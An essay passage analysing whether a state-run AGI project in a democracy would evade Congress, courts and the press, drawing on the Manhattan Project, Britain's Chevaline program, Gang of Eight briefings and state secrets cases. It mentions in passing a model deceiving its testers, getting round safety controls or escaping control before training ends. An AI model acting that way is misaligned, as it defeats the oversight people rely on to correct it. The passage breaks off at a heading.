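# Would a Government-Run AGI Project in a Democracy Behave Like a Closed Regime?

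## What it would mean for a democratic AI project to behave like a closed regime

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. A government-run AGI project would put the development of the most capable AI under direct state control. The state might take over the companies that now build it, set up an agency, or lead a consortium that keeps everyone else out. The proposals mostly concern the United States, and their backers vary widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in November 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for expropriating the AI companies in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

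As of December 2026, officials' public statements and press reports show no such project, though a wholly secret one might leave no trace in them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump said no when TIME asked him in a 28 September interview whether he would nationalise the leading AI laboratories, but added that he might take shares in them. The federal government already holds stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These include a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, though holding a stake of that size is far from running a company's laboratories.

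Two federal initiatives are more modest than their names suggest. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the first as an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". Its launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, but it leans on private firms. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, while companies contribute $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The second, the Super Intelligence Force, is a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to write a report and will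 not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

### The question and the two answers

Size alone would not force a government-run AGI project into secrecy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, a response to the commission's recommendation, Chessen and Martell (2025) point out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. The military ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while civilians ran Apollo in public. But officials who believe they are racing a rival state have reasons to hide their work. The hard question is whether a hidden project would escape the press, the courts and the legislature, as secret programs do in countries where nobody outside the government can hold it to account.

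Pessimists answer that classified programs in democracies already escape outside checks, and that an AGI project would too. Part of the reasoning comes from Chessen and Martell, who argue that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that secret, centralised development of AGI would concentrate it in a few hands. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises a related worry, that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It calls for strong oversight of a national project, with mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, because in the United States the president alone can order a launch. The chain verifies that the order is genuine but does little to limit the president.

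Optimists answer that democracies eventually restore accountability. When secret programs in democracies have come to light, legislatures have held hearings and changed the law, and courts have heard victims' claims. In a country with free elections and an independent press, officials cannot count on keeping a secret forever, and their successors may have strong reasons to open the files.

Both answers can be true of the same program, which may escape accountability for twenty years and then end in hearings, damages and a new statute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a program can escape accountability and how much harm officials can do in that time. The rest is about whether an AGI project would resemble the earlier programs closely enough to follow the same course.

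### Classification and compartments

A classified program is government work whose details are state secrets. Only people the government has cleared may see them, and disclosing them to anyone else is a crime. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, set three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. It also forbade officials to classify anything to conceal a breach of the law or spare an agency embarrassment. That rule is weak because the people best placed to notice a breach hold clearances and may not tell anyone without one.

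Some classified programs are known to exist and only their contents are secret, while for others even their existence is secret. A legislator can ask about a program named in a budget, even if the answers are given in private, but nobody can ask about a program they have never heard of.

Officials divide sensitive work into compartments, so that even people with clearance see only part of it. This limits what a spy can learn by recruiting one member of staff. In an AGI project, one compartment might cover the training methods, another the results of safety tests, and a third the military uses of the finished system. An engineer might then know that a model had deceived its testers without knowing that commanders were already relying on it, and the commanders might know nothing of the tests. Neither could give an outsider a full account of the danger, and each might reasonably assume that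 someone more senior knew both facts.

Whether anyone puts them together depends on how the project passes information upward. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects technical teams to be the first to learn of a dangerous capability. The paper proposes that they report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified abilities. Worried employees could also dissent anonymously through a stand-in. The reports would go to the project's leadership, internal auditors and risk monitors. This would restore much of the flow of information that compartments block, but only within the project, and its leaders could still keep every report from the public.

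### Five behaviours

A closed regime is a state in which no body outside the executive can compel information, stop a program or punish its officials. A working democracy is not a closed regime even if it runs secret programs, so the comparison has to be between programs rather than whole countries. State ownership alone does not show that a program behaves like one in a closed regime, because open political systems also have state-owned programs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power body, belongs to the federal government and answers to an elected Congress. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* offers it as a precedent for public control of computing and data.

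Five behaviours characterise how a closed regime runs its secret programs, and for each we can say what evidence would show it and what would count against it.

| Behaviour | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hide harm from the people harmed | They knew of an injury or a danger and kept it from those who bore it | They warned people, or told them promptly afterwards |
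| Officials punish those who disclose | Someone who reported harm lost a job, a clearance or their liberty | The law protected that person in practice |
| No outside body can compel information | Officials refused a committee, court or auditor, and nothing followed | An outside body obtained records against the program's wishes |
| No outside body can stop the program | Work went on after a vote or ruling against it, or nobody outside had the power to end it | A legislature withheld the money, or a court ordered a halt, and work ceased |
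| There is no later admission or redress | Officials went on denying the facts, and victims received nothing | The state released the record, paid compensation or tried those responsible |

The list does not include secrecy as such, because a government that keeps a weapon's design from an enemy has not hidden harm from anyone who suffered it. AI makes it harder than most technologies do to separate keeping a secret from hiding harm, because merely knowing that a danger exists may help an attacker. Suppose a project found that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A public warning would tell people about a risk to their lives, but it would also tell potential attackers that this was possible. The fair test in such a case is whether officials gave those at risk, or somebody acting for them, what they needed to protect themselves, even if they did not publish everything.

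Oversight bodies may also have legal powers they cannot use effectively. A committee entitled to demand documents, for example, may not know which ones exist. Congress can hold back money when the request is made openly, as it did with the Genesis Mission. FedScoop reported that both chambers rejected a White House plan to carve out a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. That power is much weaker when lawmakers have not approved the activity in the first place. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the administration had built up its corporate stakes without congressional approval. An AGI project might begin in a similar way. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the executive to monopolise the computing power that advanced AI needs and so shut down private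 rivals without formally nationalising them. Lawyers dispute how far this could go without Congress or the courts. If the executive did this, lawmakers would be trying to stop something already under way, which is harder than declining to start it.

The evidence for the five behaviours also becomes available at different times. Before a project begins, anyone can check the law to see whether a court or a committee would have the right to demand its records or halt its work. Concealment of harm and reprisals against people who speak out usually become visible only after a leak. Admission and redress take longer still, so that row of the table has to stay blank for a program that is running now or has not yet begun. Past cases can suggest how officials would act, but they can't prove it.

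A program may show some of these behaviours and not others, so the answer is a profile rather than a yes or no. One program's managers might conceal injuries for years and prosecute the employee who reveals them, after which a legislature ends the work and a court awards damages. Before the disclosure, the victims would be no better off than those of a closed regime, but they would eventually obtain what a closed regime would have denied them. Another program might treat its employees well and readily brief a committee of lawmakers, but neither the committee nor anyone else outside the executive could stop it. It would show only one of the five behaviours. If its managers were about to do something disastrous, that behaviour would matter more than the other four together, so adding up the rows to get a score would mislead.

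### Time, and two kinds of accountability

Two measures make the disagreement about time more exact. Exposure lag is the time from the start of a secret program or harm to the first public account of it that others can check. Rumours do not count, and neither do accusations that officials deny and nobody can test. Correction lag is the time from the same starting point to a binding change, such as a law, a ruling, an end to the program or compensation.

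Exposure lag and correction lag both depend on the starting point. A hypothetical program begins in year 0, first injures people in year 2, becomes public through leaked documents in year 9 and ends by court order in year 14. Its exposure lag is nine years and its correction lag fourteen if measured from the start of the program, but seven and twelve if measured from the first injury. Programs are comparable only if their lags are measured from the same kind of event. Every list of historical cases also unavoidably leaves out programs that nobody has exposed, so the typical delay it yields is probably too short.

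Correction normally comes after exposure, because the public has to know about a practice before it can press for a new law. But a judge or inspector with the right clearance might end an unlawful practice years before the public learns of it. These are two different kinds of control. In retrospective accountability, officials answer for a secret decision after they have carried it out and somebody has exposed it. In concurrent oversight, a body outside the program can see it and stop it while it runs. Concurrent oversight requires both knowledge of the program and the power to stop it. A committee that receives briefings but cannot act on them doesn't provide it, and neither does a court that could halt the program but never receives a case.

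Optimists can fairly say that retrospective accountability also deters misconduct, because an official who expects to face a hearing one day has a reason to behave now. The strength of that reason depends on the exposure lag. The official may still be in office if secrets tend to come out within a few years, but will probably have retired or died if they take thirty, and the hearing will then fall to successors who can apologise without suffering any consequences themselves.

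Some harms are irreversible, meaning that later exposure, elections or courts cannot undo them. Hastings-Woodhouse counts loss of control over AI more powerful than people among these harms, which means developers may not be able to learn by trial and error. According to the same paper, a model could escape control before its training was finished, or cause a catastrophe while only its developers were using it. In a classified project, the public might not know at that point that the model existed.

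The paper proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the main decisions, including the training of new models. This would give the board the information and power that concurrent oversight needs. It is less clear that the board would be outside the program, because Hastings-Woodhouse counts it as part of the project's leadership when listing who should receive reports of dangerous capabilities. Its independence would depend largely on who chose its members and whether a president who disliked a refusal could dismiss them.

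## How classified programs avoid legislatures and courts

A legislature's strongest control over the executive is its power over spending. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress has appropriated by law, and in Britain the House of Commons approves the government's spending every year. Officials who want to hide a large program from lawmakers therefore need those lawmakers' votes to fund it, unless they can use money meant for something else. The officials behind the Manhattan Project first used money meant for other purposes, then turned to a few chosen lawmakers when it ran short.

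### Paying for the American bomb

The Manhattan Project's money came partly from appropriations to the Army's Corps of Engineers and partly from a fund called "Expediting Production", according to *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised that fund himself. Neither label was exactly false, since engineers were building plants to produce a weapon, but a member of Congress who read the budget would have learned nothing about a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, held that nobody should know more than their job required. He applied this rule to members of Congress as well as to his own staff, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

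This worked while the budgets were modest. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and its leaders decided they could not get it without telling someone in Congress. President Roosevelt had them brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, General George Marshall, and Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House majority and minority leaders in Rayburn's office. Stimson went over the project's history and cost, Bush described how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall explained its place in Allied strategy. The three legislators pledged their support and promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June the two Senate party leaders and the senior member of each party on the Army appropriations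 subcommittee heard the same briefing.

Those names add up to seven. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a New York Times reporter who covers Congress, puts the number at eight and the sum that Congress authorised in 1944 at $800 million. On either count, more than 500 members voted without knowing what they were paying for. Some of them did know that an expensive secret project existed. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had mentioned it "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed, off-the-record sessions, to explain why the requests were so large. Congressional leaders told the rest of Congress that the items were part of the war effort and not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

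The seven leaders knew about the bomb but did not act as a check on the people building it. Nobody asked them to approve or refuse anything, and they agreed to help conceal the project. Bush found the first meeting "most reassuring".

The War Department turned away lawmakers who came across the project on their own. Senator Harry Truman chaired a special committee that investigated corruption and incompetence in defence work. In June 1943 its staff began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was to build its plutonium works. At Groves's request, Stimson asked Truman to leave the site out of his investigations, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. Patterson recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused to allow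 it. Truman's committee could subpoena witnesses, but he gave way because a respected secretary of war asked him to in the middle of a war. He didn't know what the project was, so he couldn't judge what he was giving up. According to the Department of Energy account, he remained unaware of the project as vice president until Roosevelt died in April 1945 and the decision to use the bomb fell to him.

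Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. Officials talked him out of a visit in late 1943. In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let him move other War Department money into the Expediting Production fund. He said that the project was highly secret, that the president had ordered it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, and he declined to answer several questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel did. On 24 February he told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Either the man asking for the money could not have told Engel what it was for, or he was misleading a member of the committee that controlled the funds.

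The next day Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that the congressional leaders choose a small party of especially discreet members to see the sites. Engel had leverage because the bill was due on the House floor within days, and a public quarrel there would have drawn attention to the project. Stimson and John Taber, a colleague of Engel's on the committee, persuaded him to drop his objections in return for a promised visit. In May 1945 Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee spent two days at the works in Tennessee, guided by Groves, and came back convinced that the government had spent the money well, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. No comparable group of senators visited any site until after the war.

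When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he put the Manhattan Project's total cost at two billion dollars. At least $1.2 billion of that had been spent before any lawmakers inspected the project. The five who visited were checking for waste, and could see whether the factories were real and the housing extravagant. They were not asked to judge whether the country should build such a weapon or how it should use one, and had no means of doing so. A fully informed Congress would quite likely have approved the money in 1944 anyway, but the practice of funding secret programs without fully informing Congress continued after the war. Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, counts "black" budgets (spending whose purpose the published accounts conceal) and minimal notification to Congress among the methods that the Manhattan Project pioneered or refined for later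 secret programs.

### Attlee's bomb and Chevaline

British governments hid nuclear spending in peacetime, whereas war explains much of what American officials did. During the war, no British cabinet or cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister from 1945, did use small committees. On 8 January 1947, at its only meeting, a special committee of ministers decided to build a British bomb. The country could not afford the project, and the ministers who controlled spending did not attend. *What's the Context?* (2022), written by government historians for the History of Government blog, calls their absence "no coincidence". So the people most likely to object to the cost were already absent from the decision before the question of telling Parliament came up.

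Parliament was told a little about the work. In November 1945, before the decision, Attlee told an MP who asked about costs that the research station at Harwell would cost about £1 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run. He added that other developments would probably require substantial spending (Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, 1945). The British Academy's *Chronology* records that in 1948 the government acknowledged in a single sentence that it was developing atomic weapons. It added that saying more would not be "in the public interest", so although MPs could now ask about the bomb, ministers could decline to answer.

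The cost of Britain's atomic bomb came out after a change of government. Winston Churchill returned to office in October 1951, was briefed on Labour's work that November, and reported to the Commons on the first British test a year later. When an MP pressed him on the cost, he replied that, as an old parliamentarian, he had been "rather astonished" to find that well over £100 million had been spent without Parliament's knowledge, according to Hansard (1952). He added that the government would follow Labour's precedents in recording such spending, and five days later he confirmed that he was content with them. In that second exchange, also in Hansard (1952), the Conservative MP Sir Herbert Williams objected that the current year's published estimates for the Ministry of Supply included exactly £100 million, which any member could have looked up. That figure covered a year after Labour had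 left office, so it does not answer Churchill's complaint about earlier spending. It does suggest that by 1952 the concealment lay partly in the wording, because the amount was published without an explanation of what it was for.

Optimists expect a new government to expose its predecessor's secrets for partisan advantage, and Churchill did. He embarrassed Labour by attacking it for spending £100 million without telling the House, but he continued the secrecy himself. In 1956 a Conservative minister refused to give the figures for nuclear weapons spending in 1951–55 (Hansard, 1956), and in 1957 another refused to estimate the cost of a hydrogen bomb (Hansard, 1957). The Labour MP Emrys Hughes reminded both ministers of Churchill's attack, but they still refused.

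The Chevaline program went further, because both parties kept it secret. Chevaline was a redesign of the front end of Britain's American-made Polaris nuclear missiles to help them get past improving Soviet defences. Edward Heath's Conservative government pressed ahead with it in the early 1970s and the Labour governments of 1974–79 continued it, so neither party's leaders could expose the other without exposing themselves. In November 1979 Francis Pym, the new Conservative defence secretary, told an MP that the government was continuing "the programme to maintain the effectiveness of the current Polaris force", according to Hansard (1979). An MP could not have learned from that answer that the program was a major new weapon development that would cost about £1 billion.

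Pym named Chevaline and gave that figure on 24 January 1980, in what he described as the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons for 15 years (Hansard, 1980). By then development was close to completion. A week later he refused to break the cost down by year, saying this would reveal the project's timetable, but said that spending was past its peak (Hansard, 1980). Parliament therefore learned the cost when cancelling could save little. The Royal Navy had the system in service by the summer of 1982, and the government's estimate of the final cost had not changed (Hansard, 1983).

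Some reform came after the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported on Chevaline in its 1981–82 session. In July 1982, at the committee's request, the Ministry of Defence began sending it a yearly table of every defence project with more than £200 million of authorised spending, along with a separate table of nuclear projects. The committee's chairman then asked for earlier warning, while projects were still at the definition stage, and the ministry agreed to see what it could do, according to Hansard (1987). But the ministry also told the committee that the national interest might require it to withhold a project from Parliament and even from the committee. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts for Parliament, would then expect to consult the committee's chairman, according to a ministerial answer a few days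 later in Hansard (1987), so parliamentary control of the most sensitive projects might be limited to a discussion between the auditor and one MP.

### What eight informed leaders can do

The United States has written into law its wartime habit of informing only a handful of congressional leaders. A covert action is a secret operation meant to influence events abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must report each one to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances affecting the country's vital interests, the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress tightened the rules in 2010, requiring the president to give written reasons for restricting a briefing, tell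 the other committee members that it took place and describe its subject in general terms, and reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

A domestic AGI project would not clearly count as a covert action. If the Pentagon ran it, it would more likely be a special access program, the military's term for a program with tighter controls than its level of classification requires. The Defense Department must notify the committees that oversee and fund it 30 days before starting such a program, and must report on all of them every year. But the secretary of defense may leave information about especially sensitive programs out of the report and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Those members would be in much the same position as the eight members of Congress who are briefed on the most sensitive covert actions.

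Members who hear such a secret can rarely do much about it. The law on covert action explicitly does not require Congress to approve an operation before it begins, so no vote follows the briefing. A leader who wanted to stop an activity through legislation or the budget would need the votes of a majority of colleagues but could not tell them why. Leaders usually cannot bring staff to the briefing either, though staff do most of the detailed work of oversight. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney after a briefing on a secret surveillance program. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the activities fully, let alone endorse them. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued.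 When newspapers exposed the program more than two years later, the administration pointed out that it had briefed congressional leaders.

Defenders of this arrangement argue that presidents may be franker with eight people than with forty, and that the leaders of Congress can put pressure on a White House in other ways. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan for covert help to candidates in Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected. An experienced politician could judge that plan at once on political grounds, but Rockefeller had to assess a technical system and the legal theory behind it. Legislators briefed on whether an AI model's safety tests are adequate would face a problem more like Rockefeller's.

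A member could also reveal the secret. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in the course of their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War into a subcommittee's record, and he was not punished. But either chamber may discipline its members or take away their committee seats, and disclosure informs foreign governments as well as voters. Members often worry about a program because its subject is dangerous, and that danger also makes them reluctant to speak.

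### Reynolds and the evidence a judge never saw

Courts can't open inquiries on their own. Someone has to sue, show an injury, and prove the facts. The facts of a secret program are hard to prove because the evidence is usually in government files.

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died. Three of them were civilian engineers, and their widows sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The Air Force refused, claiming that releasing the documents would endanger national security. The trial judge proposed to read them alone, and when the government refused that too, he treated negligence as established and awarded damages of $225,000. An appeals court upheld his decision.

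The Supreme Court reversed the award in United States v. Reynolds (1953), by six votes to three. The justices recognised a state secrets privilege, which the head of the department must claim formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim. But if the circumstances satisfy the judge that the danger is real, the judge should not insist on seeing the documents, and no degree of need can overcome the privilege. The widows settled for $170,000.

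The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it on the internet in 2000. It didn't describe the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires, and that the crew had made mistakes in the emergency. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that officials had deceived the justices. A federal appeals court refused in 2005 because the original claim could have been an honest one about the workings of the B-29 and its mission, which were still sensitive in 1950. The courts have never found that anyone lied. Even if no one did, the procedure was weak because no judge had read the report. A judge who had read it could have given the widows the parts about maintenance and withheld anything sensitive.

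Later courts have let the state secrets privilege end whole lawsuits, not just exclude a single document. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, sued over his abduction and detention by the CIA, which had apparently mistaken him for someone else. Although newspapers had already reported most of the story, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2007 because neither side could argue it without state secrets.

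### Standing, and a court that hears one side

Plaintiffs in federal court must also have standing, meaning that they must show an actual or imminent injury to themselves which the court could remedy. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Their work involved confidential calls and emails with people the government might monitor. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they lacked standing. Justice Alito wrote that the injury had to be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another, that the surveillance court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that the plaintiffs would be on the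 line when it did. Some had paid for flights to avoid talking by phone, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they merely fear. The four dissenters considered interception highly likely and thought this should be enough for standing.

Only the government knew whom it was monitoring, so only the government could have supplied the missing proof. Its lawyers had assured the justices that someone would be able to challenge the law, because prosecutors would have to notify defendants when they used evidence obtained under it. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving that notice. They began to do so in late 2013.

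The surveillance court in Alito's chain, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, does see secret evidence. Congress created it in 1978. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal courts, and they sit in private and normally hear only government lawyers. Between 1979 and 2012 they considered roughly 34,000 surveillance applications and refused about a dozen. That count leaves out what happens before a final application, though critics cite it as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp. The court's presiding judge told senators in 2013 that over a three-month period the judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. In 2011 another of its judges found part of one collection program unconstitutional, and the government had to change it.

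That 2011 ruling is a case of concurrent oversight, but it also shows the limit of a court that hears only one side. The judge learned of the problem because the government told him, and he complained that it was the third time in less than three years that officials had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major program. An opposing lawyer might have uncovered the problem earlier. In 2015 Congress let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in novel or significant cases. No similar court exists for secret programs in general, and an AGI project would come before this court only if it needed surveillance orders.

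### When the courts did act

Courts have sometimes ruled against a president quickly and in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman announced on radio and television that the government was taking over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued at once. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, and he returned the mills the same day. Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Later courts have relied more heavily on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which argued that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authority, on uncertain ground when Congress is silent, and weakest when acting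 against its will.

The Pentagon Papers case moved faster still. On 13 June 1971 the New York Times began publishing extracts from the Defense Department's classified history of the Vietnam War, which Gravel later read from. Two days later the government obtained a temporary order stopping further publication. American courts presume that orders blocking publication in advance, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional. On 30 June the Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying one. Several justices noted that Congress had passed no law authorising the injunction. The history covered events only up to 1968, so its release risked embarrassment more clearly than military harm.

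Eight years later, in March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin did bar publication. The Progressive, a small political magazine, had planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland held no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, visits and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even if the government had no part in it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The judge distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical while the article was technical, and because this time a statute authorised an injunction. He also reasoned that the harm from delaying an article could be repaired, whereas the spread of hydrogen bombs might lead to nuclear war. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing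 much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on the born-secret doctrine.

In ACLU v. Clapper (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the National Security Agency's classified program to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The plaintiffs, who included the American Civil Liberties Union, could show standing where Amnesty International had failed, because a leaked court order proved that the agency was taking the records of a phone company they used. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing the statute in 2010 and 2011. The court rejected this because many members had not known about the program when they voted. If other courts follow that reasoning, an executive that hides a program from most of Congress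 cannot later treat members' votes as consent. The judges did not order an immediate halt, because the statute was weeks from expiring and Congress was already debating a replacement. In June 2015 Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection.

| Case | Could the challenger prove the facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds (1953) | No, the report was in Air Force files | Widows lost their award and settled for less |
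| Clapper v. Amnesty (2013) | No, only the government knew whom it monitored | Court dismissed the suit |
| The Progressive (1979) | Yes, the magazine had the article | Judge barred publication for about six months |
| Youngstown (1952) | Yes, the president had announced the seizure | Truman returned the mills within eight weeks |
| Pentagon Papers (1971) | Yes, the newspapers had the documents | Publication resumed about two weeks after the first order |
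| ACLU v. Clapper (2015) | Yes, after a leak | Court found the program unlawful nearly two years after the suit began |

The government pleaded national security in all six cases in the table. The cases differed most in who had to prove something and whether they had the evidence, though six cases are too few to prove a rule. The widows and Amnesty International had to prove facts that the government held, so secrecy defeated them. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government was asking for the order, and its difficulty in explaining the danger counted against it. Youngstown involved hardly any disputed facts, since nobody doubted that the president had seized the mills. The results are not evidence that judges are bolder on some subjects than on others. The wiretapping lawyers and the phone-records plaintiffs both challenged secret surveillance, but only the phone-records plaintiffs had a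 leaked document.

The Progressive case does not fit this pattern so neatly. The magazine had all the facts it needed, but it was still barred from publishing for six months because a statute supported the government and the judge feared irreversible harm. If an engineer on an AGI project wanted to publish evidence that a model had got round its safety controls, government lawyers could similarly argue that the details would help a hostile state or a criminal do the same. They would lack a statute, since the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. A Congress that set up a national AGI project might well include one in the legislation.

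The steel case is a better guide to how such a project would start than to how it would run. If a president seized the AI companies without clear authority from Congress, their owners could sue within days, because they would have standing, lawyers and undisputed facts. But companies that joined in return for contracts or a share of the profits would have no reason to sue. Once the work was secret, the people left to sue would be members of the public who feared an accident, and they would have to show that injury from a model they had never seen was certainly impending.

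## How secrets reach the press, and why the number of insiders matters

The facts of a classified program become public in three ways. The first is through leaks by insiders, whether deliberate or careless. The plaintiffs in the phone-records case could prove their claim only because Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had given a secret court order to journalists. The second is through people outside the program who are harmed by it and work out who was responsible. Khaled el-Masri, for example, described his abduction to reporters. The third is through official records, which a lawsuit, an audit or routine declassification can release. The B-29 accident report in the Reynolds case became public this way.

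Outsiders rarely expose a secret program, even with access to records, unless an insider helps. People who fall ill years after a release of radiation may never connect the two. If a secret AI system broke into a company's network, the company might detect the intrusion without learning whose system it was. Anyone can request American government records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, but agencies may withhold classified ones. They may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. This reply dates from the 1970s, when a reporter asked the CIA about its efforts to keep a secret ship, the Glomar Explorer, out of the news. Like legislators, requesters need to know what to ask for, and they often learn this from an insider.

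### Leaks from the Manhattan Project

Some 130,000 people helped build the atomic bomb, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The wartime Office of Censorship gave editors long lists of subjects to avoid, and in June 1943 its director, Byron Price, asked them to help keep the project secret by not mentioning atomic energy. Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that the system was voluntary and carried no fines.

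Manhattan Project counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who had no right to it, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, a Federation of American Scientists article that draws on the project's declassified official history. Most involved careless talk. Agents investigated even the harmless cases. When several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, agents traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply to them.

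The worst press leak came from a tourist, John Raper, a columnist for the Cleveland Press. In March 1944, after a holiday in New Mexico, he published an article about a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described how workers passed unfinished parts to one another, and reported talk of huge explosions. Security officers concluded that he had combined local gossip with a published biography of Oppenheimer. General Groves stopped the story from spreading, and the Office of Censorship talked Time magazine out of a related article. According to Wellerstein, Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

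Readers in Cleveland still did not learn about the bomb. Raper passed on guesses about poison gas and a beam that stopped aircraft engines, which nobody could check. The first public account that others could check came from the government, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence learned more about the bomb than American voters did, because it had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The project's officials believed in 1944 that they had stopped spies from obtaining much of value, but Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were wrong.

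Wartime conditions explain part of this. The official history attributed secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and reporters were more willing to cooperate than they are now. But editors have held stories in peacetime too. In early 1975 the CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded several news organisations not to report that the Glomar Explorer was built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story that March anyway. A request like Colby's works only while every editor who has the story agrees to it, so it can delay publication, but probably not for long.

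### What an insider may lawfully do

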